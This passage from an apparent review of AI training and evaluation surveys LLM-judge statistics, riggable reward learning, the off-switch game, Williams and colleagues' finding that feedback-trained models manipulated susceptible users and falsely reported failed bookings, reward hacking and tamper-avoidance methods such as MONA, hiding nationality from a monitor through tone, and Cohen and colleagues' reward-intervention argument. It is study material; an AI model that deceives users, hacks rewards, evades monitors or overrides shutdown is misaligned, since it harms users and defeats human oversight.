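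The number of labels needed is manageable. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels, half for good answers and half for bad, give a 95% confidence interval less than 0.1 wide if the observed rate is 0.3, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. A less accurate judge needs more labels because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which magnifies any random error in the observed rate. In the example with training, the error is multiplied by 1.4 before training and by 2.5 afterwards.

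A developer could also skip the judge and use the same human labels to estimate the pass rate directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and many human labels. If sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, the corrected estimate is the more precise one when

$$\theta(1-\theta)\;\ge\;\frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the true pass rate. The left side is largest at $\theta=0.5$, and even there the judge must be right at least 85% of the time. A judge that is right 95% of the time helps for any true rate between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

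### Many model labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the human labels. The judge labels a large set of $n$ answers, and people label a small random sample of $m$ answers of the same kind, which the judge labels too. Write $\bar J_n$ and $\bar J_m$ for the judge's pass rates on the large set and the sample, and $\bar H_m$ for the human pass rate on the sample. The estimate is

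$$\hat\theta=\bar J_n+\big(\bar H_m-\bar J_m\big)$$

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 of them, it passes 160 and people pass 150. People's pass rate is 5 points lower, so the estimate of their pass rate on all 10,000 is 75%. This estimate is correct on average however biased the judge is, because the sample measures the bias directly, and the developer doesn't have to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

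The method can still fail if the labels are out of date. In the earlier example, the true rate before training was 1.4 points above the observed rate. Adding 1.4 points to the new observed rate would give 81.4%, when the true rate is 75%. This correction would be wrong even if only the share of good answers had changed and the judge's error rates had stayed the same. The sensitivity and specificity correction handles that case.

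The judge's labels add more precision when the judge disagrees with people less often. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the combined estimate, which is mostly the variance of the human–judge difference divided by the number of human labels. With the judge from before training, 200 human labels and 10,000 judge labels are as precise as about 310 human labels alone. With the degraded judge, the combined estimate is slightly less precise than an estimate from the 200 human labels alone.

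A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight $w$:

$$\hat\theta_w=\bar H_m+w\,\big(\bar J_n-\bar J_m\big)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. The best weight for the degraded judge is about 0.46, which makes the 200 labels worth about 245. The best weight for the judge before training is about 0.67, which makes them worth about 375.

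Such savings seem to be limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Judges can therefore save the least human effort when evaluating frontier models, because no better model is available to judge them.

The results are rough when there are very few labels. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), rankings made with correct labels for 5% of the items had a correlation of 0.77 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.89) with the true ranking on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. It also matters which answers are labeled. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume this choice doesn't depend on earlier votes, and extends them to cases where it does.

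These corrections apply to averages. A developer can use them to learn that the judge passes 5% too many answers, but not which ones, so they don't fix the individual scores a learner trains on. They also depend on the human labels being right. If the people who provide the labels share a bias towards confident or agreeable answers, the corrected rate will include that bias.

### Panels of judges

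Developers can also try to cancel out biases by combining judges from different companies. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

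The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Judges from the same company were only slightly more alike than the rest, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
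| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Changing the prompt's wording or adding randomness to the judges' answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering, a common remedy for superficial judging, made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining votes didn't help much either. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a majority vote on MNLI, as one might expect when errors are correlated.

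A strong judge can be more accurate than a panel that includes it, even if the judges' errors are independent. Take one judge who is right 90% of the time and two who are each right with probability $a$. In a majority vote, the two change the outcome only when they agree with each other against the strong judge. That helps with probability $0.1a^2$ and hurts with probability $0.9(1-a)^2$, so adding them improves accuracy only if $a$ is above 0.75. If they tend to make the same mistakes as the strong judge, they will correct it less often and must be even more accurate to be worth including.

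Verga and colleagues had earlier found that panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges. Kohli reconciles the results by noting that they compared panels with the average single judge, whereas he compared them with the best one. Finding the best judge takes labelled data, so a panel is still a reasonable choice for a developer who has none. A developer who can get a few hundred human labels may do better using them to pick a single judge.

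Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. When they didn't all agree, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable, but nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong label. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since human labellers also disagreed on many of the items.

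The evidence that learners exploit judges calls for the same caution, because it rests largely on other models' verdicts. If Mahmoud and colleagues' three reference judges were as correlated as Kohli's, they would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. Any trick that works on the training judge and all three reference judges would look like a real improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such shared failures.

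Newer models may not make more varied mistakes, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Kohli drew ten human labels at a time and estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes as his model judges on the same items. He calculates that halving the correlation between judges to 0.20 would raise the value of nine judges from 2.2 independent votes to 3.5, and suggests that mixing people and models on a panel might be one way to do this.

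## Learners whose behaviour changes the rater or the lesson

A learner's behaviour can affect the feedback it learns from. A chatbot can change what users believe or want before they rate it, and a system that chooses whom to ask can affect the answer it gets. By contrast, a learner can exploit a fixed model judge, but nothing the learner writes changes the judge's standards.

### Asking the parent with the convenient answer

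Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study learners that work out their goal and pursue it at the same time. Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to value. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts a reward function $R_B$, which gives a reward of 10; if the parent says "doctor", the child adopts $R_D$, which gives only 1. Whether the learning process is sound depends on what the child already believes about the parents' answers.

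| What the child believes before asking | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None on the goal | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Can change the goal, but not the odds of each goal | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Determines the goal | Riggable |

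Let $\mu$ be the environment, which here means the pair of answers the parents would give, and let $h$ be the history of everything the learner did and observed. A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $P(R\mid\mu)$ links environments to goals and the learner's conclusions always satisfy

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The learner's actions then affect only how much it finds out about $\mu$. If the parents are sure to agree, the child can find out which of two worlds it lives in by asking either one.

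No such rule exists if the answers are independent. Suppose the child asks the mother and she says "banker", which makes the child certain of $R_B$. The father could have said either, so the rule must assign $R_B$ to the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". But if the child instead asks the father and he says "doctor", the same argument shows that the rule must assign $R_D$ to that same world.

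A process is unriggable if the average reward function the learner ends up with,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays so from any later point in the process. With independent answers, the average is $(R_B+R_D)/2$ whichever parent the child asks. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the average is $R_B$ or $R_D$, depending on whom the child asks.

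A learner with a riggable process may accept a certain loss to get an easier goal. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. Asking the father would then give more reward under either reward function, 10 rather than 9 under $R_B$ and 1 rather than 0 under $R_D$. But asking the mother leads to $R_B$ and a reward of 9, while asking the father leads to $R_D$ and a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. They also show that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

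Being unriggable isn't enough, however. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a learner plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can reverse the goal, so that the goal is for its opponent to win. Either way, "white wins" and "black wins" each have a probability of one half of being the goal, so the process is unriggable. But the learner will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The condition restricts only how likely each goal is overall, not which goal goes with which side.

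### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling a learner to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope. The learner can't change a goal that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write the goal in an hour, the learner can write its own. If the learner is instead told to pursue the goal that someone would have written had the learner never been switched on, tampering with the envelope doesn't change its goal.

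Formally, designers choose a default policy $\pi$ and define the correct goal by what the original process would have concluded under it:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

If the default is to ask the mother, the goal is whatever she would say, even if the learner never asks her.

They tested this in a small grid where the father is closer than the mother and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The learner can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The table gives the average reward according to the mother's answer.

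| Prior belief | Standard learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5: asks the mother, then gets the money | 9.9: goes straight to the money |
| Both say "doctor" | −0.1: asks nobody and takes the money | 0.9: goes straight to the stethoscope |
| Independent answers | 2.45: asks the father | 5.0: asks the mother |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | 5.2: asks the father | 5.2: asks the father |

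When both parents would say "doctor", the standard learner avoids asking. Until it asks, it values both careers equally, so it counts the money as worth 5. It can predict the answer, but the process changes its goal only if it hears the answer.

The result for independent answers depends on treating the mother's answer as correct, which is also how the counterfactual learner defines its goal. The first result doesn't depend on this, because walking to the mother to hear a known answer wastes four steps whichever career is right.

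Designers applying the remedy have to choose the default policy in advance and define terms such as "parent" and "asking" precisely enough for a machine. The learner has to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, because people often notice a mistake in a reward function only after watching a learner exploit it. If the correct goal is what someone would have written without ever seeing the learner act, those discoveries can't change it.

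An uninfluenceable process can also learn the wrong thing. It guarantees that the learner's goal depends on a fact the learner can't control, but designers still have to pick a fact that reflects what people want.

### Why an uncertain learner might defer

Assistance games also treat the goal as a fixed fact. A person and a learner share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the learner treats her behaviour as evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that uncertainty about what designers want encourages such a learner to keep its sources of feedback reliable.

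Uncertainty about what a person wants can give a learner a reason to let her switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) considers a learner that can act at once or first let a person decide whether to stop it. Let $U$ be the value of the action to her, and let switching off be worth 0. If she always decides correctly, deferring to her is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off.

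Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10, the learner thinks it is good with probability $p$, and the person makes the right decision with probability $q$. Then

$$\text{act}=10(2p-1),\qquad \text{defer}=10(p+q-1)$$

A learner that favours acting should defer to the person exactly when her reliability, $q$, exceeds its confidence, $p$. If $p=0.6$ and the person is never wrong, deferring is worth 6 and acting is worth 2.

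The incentive to defer therefore depends on the learner's model of the rater. Suppose the rater is right 95% of the time, but the learner estimates 55%. With $p=0.6$, the learner calculates that deferring is worth 1.5 and acts without asking, although deferring is actually worth 5.5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that errors in the set of possible reward functions can also remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. If an action is good under every reward function the learner considers, the learner can explain the shutdown command only as a mistake.

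Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of fully updated deference, applies even without an obvious modelling error. A learner has reason to consult a person while she can still teach it something, but that reason weakens as it learns and its confidence $p$ rises. If a person who is right 90% of the time presses the switch when $p=0.95$, the learner's confidence falls only to 68%, so it should overrule her and carry on. Even if she is never wrong, deferring is better than acting by only $10(1-p)$, which is 0.1 at $p=0.99$ and could be less than the loss from a slight delay.

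If the learner's probabilities are accurate, overruling her is arguably right, because the action serves her values in 68% of such cases. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) makes a related argument, showing that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders. But the case for overruling her assumes an accurate model, and people most need a working off switch when the model is wrong.

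Another reply is to give the learner a broad prior, so that it never rules out the person's true values. This helps with Carey's case, but even an uncertain learner will stop deferring once it is more confident in its own judgment than in hers. A broader prior also makes her values harder to identify. Uesato and colleagues add that, in practice, neural networks don't readily provide accurate estimates of their own uncertainty.

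Carey instead recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. Designers would not have to get the whole prior right. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of doing this.

### When the person's values change

The standard assistance game leaves the person's values fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their formal setting, each moment has a state of the world $s$ and a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers everything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both:

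$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good by the person's old values and bad by the new ones.

A standard learner simply adds up "the reward", without specifying whose evaluation counts at each step. The way engineers collect feedback then settles the question. A recommender system trained on clicks, for instance, uses each person's evaluation at the time of the click:

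$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a recommender system that maximises Bob's total ratings can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes in conspiracies, he rates each further recommendation at 100. If doing nothing scores 0, influencing him matches that total after two steps and exceeds it from the third onwards. The system therefore has an incentive to change him, although he would have objected at the start. This is true even if the system predicts Bob's clicks correctly, because its objective counts the approval it has created.

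Using Bob's initial values avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one. Relying on initial values can even lead to changes the person comes to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. A system that pursues his original ambition encourages him to write, and continues even after he starts to rate each moment of it at −10.

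Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment:

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so changing Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views, or pushes Derek into a life he hates |
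| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Cannot improve on that development, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system leaves the natural development of their values unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, ignoring later steps | Still allows quick forms of influence, and limits what the system can do |
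| Privileged | One set of values that designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person's values |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, their own proposal, requires that no possible version of the person would prefer the system to have done nothing. Among policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. A tutor could change a student's interests if the student would approve both before and after the change. But Bob's original self objects to any influence, so the system has to do nothing.

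They suggest that standard RLHF for language models resembles the final-reward notion, since raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer persuades them, training uses the judgment they make afterwards. This interpretation is one of several possible, and it fits best when the answer really changes the rater's views instead of just hiding a fault.

The comparison uses small, invented examples, so it shows that each notion can fail but not how often it would. But Carroll and colleagues gave the system complete knowledge of people's values and how they change, and the conflicts remained, so better data about Bob would not settle which version of his values the system should serve. They also point out that the same numbers, showing an initial dislike followed by lasting approval, could describe a change most people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy exercise. The formal model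 alone can't distinguish the two cases, so designers have to make a moral judgement about which influence is legitimate.

Defining influence also requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues compare the person's development with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This baseline is hard to estimate for a service people use every day.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn to exploit the people who rate them. The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models. The researchers then trained it to make the highest-rated conversations more likely and the lowest-rated ones less likely.

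They built four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-talk, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence.
- In booking-assistance, a booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error.
- In action-advice, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and were happier later in the conversation if they did it.
- In political-questions, users wanted agreement with their views.

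When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin before an important evening, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The false bookings resemble the hidden errors in the CUDA example. Action-advice comes closest to changing the rater, because the model's advice affected what users did, which affected their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks of harmful choices, which made users more likely to make those choices.

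In real life, many people would give a therapist a low rating for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with only 2% of users giving exploitable feedback. The model could see a short history of each user, with clues to their character. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to behave appropriately with the rest. In one pair of test conversations, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model gave sensible advice to the user whose history described him as independent, but told the one described as gullible that his family and staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

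A small minority of susceptible users can be enough to make harmful encouragement raise total ratings. Suppose such encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. Among 1,000 users, 20 of them susceptible, encouraging everyone would lower the total by 960. If the model encourages only the users it identifies as susceptible, and it correctly identifies 18 of the 20 but misidentifies 1% of the others, the total rises by about 8. If it misidentifies 2% of the others, the total falls by about 2. The incentive therefore depends more on how well the model can tell users apart than on how common susceptible users are.

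In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the model could also identify them from arbitrary traits, subtle differences in the opening message, or what they said in a second turn, though some of these cues were a little harder to use. Paid raters are safer from this kind of targeting because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters.

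#### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in standard safety data, including HH-RLHF. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. The tests also failed to detect the problem in the model trained with 2% susceptible users. It scored about the same as the original model because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

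The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, written principles or a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoing often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every environment. In therapy-talk and political-questions, GPT-4o-mini removed much of the obvious harm, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

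In the booking-assistance task, vetoing stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. When one user wondered whether reading subtitles for several films would be tiring, the model agreed and suggested trying a short film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. A judge would find this harder to recognise as harmful than a lie, because the same advice could be sincere.

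#### Simulated and real users

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including what they would reward. The results therefore show what a model learns if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough for a model to learn the behaviour. That answers the objection about numbers, but real users may be harder for the model to identify, change their minds later, or rate too few conversations for it to learn the pattern. Testing this with real people would be expensive and, for topics such as drug use, might be unethical.

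Evidence from deployed systems is suggestive but much less direct. The GPT-4o update described earlier fits the pattern, but OpenAI changed several things at once. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. The researchers don't have evidence that this training caused the behaviour.

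Users can also respond in ways a simulation leaves out. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from people who noticed sycophancy, some of whom stopped chatting with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. If such people stop rating conversations, a larger share of the ratings will come from people who like the behaviour. None of these sources shows a model learning from real users' ratings to single out vulnerable users.

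### Shorter horizons

One way to discourage a learner from changing people is to reward it only for the immediate result of each action, so that it gains nothing from a person's later enthusiasm. Carroll and colleagues find that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives each more time to increase the reward. They prove, for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of values, that influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon whenever it leads to a higher average reward.

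But a short horizon can also exclude the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later makes people trust the recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. Williams and colleagues also produced their manipulative models with horizons of only one or two steps. They found that horizons of up to ten steps didn't make the behaviour significantly worse, though they attribute this to unstable training.

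Shortening the horizon also has a drawback, because the learner may stop preparing for later steps. If only the finished program earns a reward, a short-sighted assistant has no reason to write tests first. Engineers can compensate by having raters judge how useful each action is likely to be in the long run.

### Separating the judged action from the action taken

A learner trained on such approval can still influence the rater within a single step. Decoupled approval, proposed by Uesato and colleagues, weakens the incentive to do so. In each situation, the learner draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the rater about the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the rater's answer.

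Suppose a learner can either work or manipulate its rater. The rater scores work at 1 and manipulation at 0, but manipulating her adds 10 to her next score. If she scores the action the learner took, manipulation gets 10 and work gets 1. Now suppose the learner takes each action half the time and asks her to score an action drawn independently of the one it took. Whichever action she scores, she has been manipulated half the time, which adds 5 to the average score for each. Work then averages 6 and manipulation 5, so training favours work.

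In general, if the recorded approval is $\delta(s,k)+c$, where $\delta$ is the true approval and $c$ depends only on the action taken, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The term with $c$ vanishes because $a$ and $k$ are independent and $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ averages to zero.

Uesato and colleagues studied agents that can alter their own feedback, using a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Pairs of blocks store the feedback as the distance between them, so the agent can change its recorded score by moving a block.

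| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

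Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with short-sighted approval. Agents trained on ordinary approval didn't seek out the blocks, but still moved them when they came across them. Decoupling reduced this further, and with policy gradients the tampering rate was no higher than for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

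These results depend on very accurate approval. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, and the theory assumes a rater who knows the environment well enough to judge each action's long-term value. The guarantee also requires tampering to raise or lower all scores equally. A better mood might raise all of a person's scores roughly equally, but someone persuaded that flattery is helpful will raise her score for flattery in particular. In the example above, if manipulation adds 10 only when the question is about manipulation, it scores 5 on average and work scores 1, so training favours manipulation again. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption.

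### Approving plans without seeing the results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a short horizon with approval for a different purpose. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which a learner gets a high reward through several actions that work only together. An ordinary learner chooses its action to maximise the current reward plus all expected future rewards. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, maximises only

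$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The learner can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains why both parts are needed: a learner rewarded only for approval could still spend many steps influencing the approval it gets later.

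Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with Gemini 1.5 Flash on two two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs then passed. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to program badly at first so that training had something to improve, and this instruction may have affected how it learned.

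In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively and used the tone to decide. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

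The method works only if approval doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the learner again passed on nationality through the tone of its text, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan seems good without using the plan's results to correct that judgement.

MONA would probably prevent a system from learning some good moves. AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players, once made a move that experts took for a blunder until its value became clear. An overseer would not have approved such a move in advance. In a simple grid task, the researchers also found that when approval was less accurate, the system needed a longer horizon to perform well, but a longer horizon made reward hacking more likely. They don't recommend MONA for current systems,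 for which they think monitoring for reward hacking is better.

MONA also does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. It would do little about therapy-talk, where a single flattering answer earns the good rating. It could help with action-advice if someone rated the advice when the model gave it, before the user's later happiness could affect the rating. But that person would have to recognise bad advice without seeing its consequences.

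Farquhar and colleagues discuss the opposite approach to sycophancy, taken by Liang and colleagues, who show raters a simulation of an answer's consequences. This helps raters who would otherwise reward an answer that feels good now but does harm later. But it also makes approval depend on outcomes, so a learner that can affect those outcomes regains an incentive to arrange them over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer that raters rely on foresight when judging very capable systems, and would leave single-step deception to other methods of oversight.

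## Learners that predict the verdict instead of the task

Engineers can build a model of the rater's beliefs into the training formula, but a capable learner may also form its own model of the rater. It could use this model to correct for her mistakes and work out what she values. It could also just predict which answers she will approve and produce those, including answers she would approve by mistake.

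Evaluators watched a robot hand on video and marked its performance. One hypothesis is that the marks track whether the hand grasped the ball, and another is that they track what the evaluators will record.

| What happened | What evaluators record | Prediction if marks track the grasp | Prediction if marks track the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball in plain view | Grasp | Grasp | Grasp |
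| The hand obviously misses | No grasp | No grasp | No grasp |
| The hand stops in front of the ball and seems to hold it | Grasp | No grasp | Grasp |
| The hand grasps the ball where the camera can't see | No grasp | Grasp | No grasp |

Examples like the first two rows fit both hypotheses equally well, so seeing more of them doesn't help the learner choose between the two. Suppose that under each hypothesis, 5% of marks are random slips. An error like those in the last two rows has a probability of 5% if marks track the grasp and 95% if they track the record, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the record by 19. A learner that starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the grasp will favour the record after five such errors.

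Only errors that the learner can predict have this effect. If an evaluator occasionally clicks the wrong button, the error is a slip under both hypotheses, so the odds stay the same. A misleading camera angle or a consistent bias does more damage because the learner can predict the errors it causes.

If engineers notice an error and correct the label, it no longer counts against the hypothesis that the labels track real grasps. The corrected label also fits the hypothesis that the learner should predict whatever was recorded, if that means the label after review. Every label in the training data fits this second hypothesis, so careful checking can at best make the first fit equally well. The learner could also fit all four rows by assuming that evaluators want real grasps and sometimes misjudge them. Engineers can't tell from the evaluators' marks whether this is right or whether the evaluators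 want the appearance of a grasp, so they need a normative assumption to prefer the first account.

### When the reward is a number on a screen

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) find the same ambiguity in reward in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the display, and a program passes the number to an agent as its reward. Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw.

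The agent can test whether its reward depends on what the camera records by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward will follow the card, because the designers connected the reward to the camera. If the agent concludes that only the recorded number matters, Cohen and colleagues write, "no observation can refute that".

The test can be worth trying even if the agent thinks it will probably fail. Suppose the box shows 0.6 at every step, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it loses one step's reward if the test fails. If the test works, the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step, a total gain of 400. So it should try the card if it thinks the chance that the reward follows the camera is more than about 0.15%.

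The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally, which includes running tests that are worth their cost.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs little under either of them.
- Its possible actions are varied enough to include some way of interfering with its reward.
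- It can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it, if that is possible at all.

Based on these, Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind to outcompete people for resources such as energy, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

Some researchers respond by trying to design agents for which one of the assumptions is false. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe design principles meant to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. Cohen and colleagues themselves discuss short planning horizons, imitating people, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, but have concerns about each.

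Another reply is that the argument describes an agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and plans to achieve it, whereas a trained network may do neither. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a network can consistently earn high reward without representing reward. A robot hand, for example, might have learned movements that tend to end in a grasp. This is a good objection to treating every trained system as a reward maximiser, but whether a particular model represents its grader is an empirical question.

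### Human simulators and direct translators

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a system that answers questions about what happened instead of acting for reward. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. If a thief is going to swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, an accurate predictor must somehow represent this, even though the predicted video looks fine. Engineers want to train a second part, the reporter, to use the information in the predictor to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

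Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state and $o$ the actions and video that a person can see. Two reporters could learn to answer:

- The direct translator computes $T(z)$, which converts the predictor's understanding into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, this reporter finds the position of the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator computes $H(o)$, the answer a person would give after seeing the actions and the video.

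People supply the training answers, so by definition the human simulator matches every one of them. The direct translator matches them only where people are right, so if people mislabel 1% of the examples, the direct translator has a 1% error rate in training while the human simulator has none. If people make no mistakes in training, the two are tied, and it isn't obvious which one training will find. They differ later, when the AI carries out a plan too complicated for people to follow, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video would convince a person.

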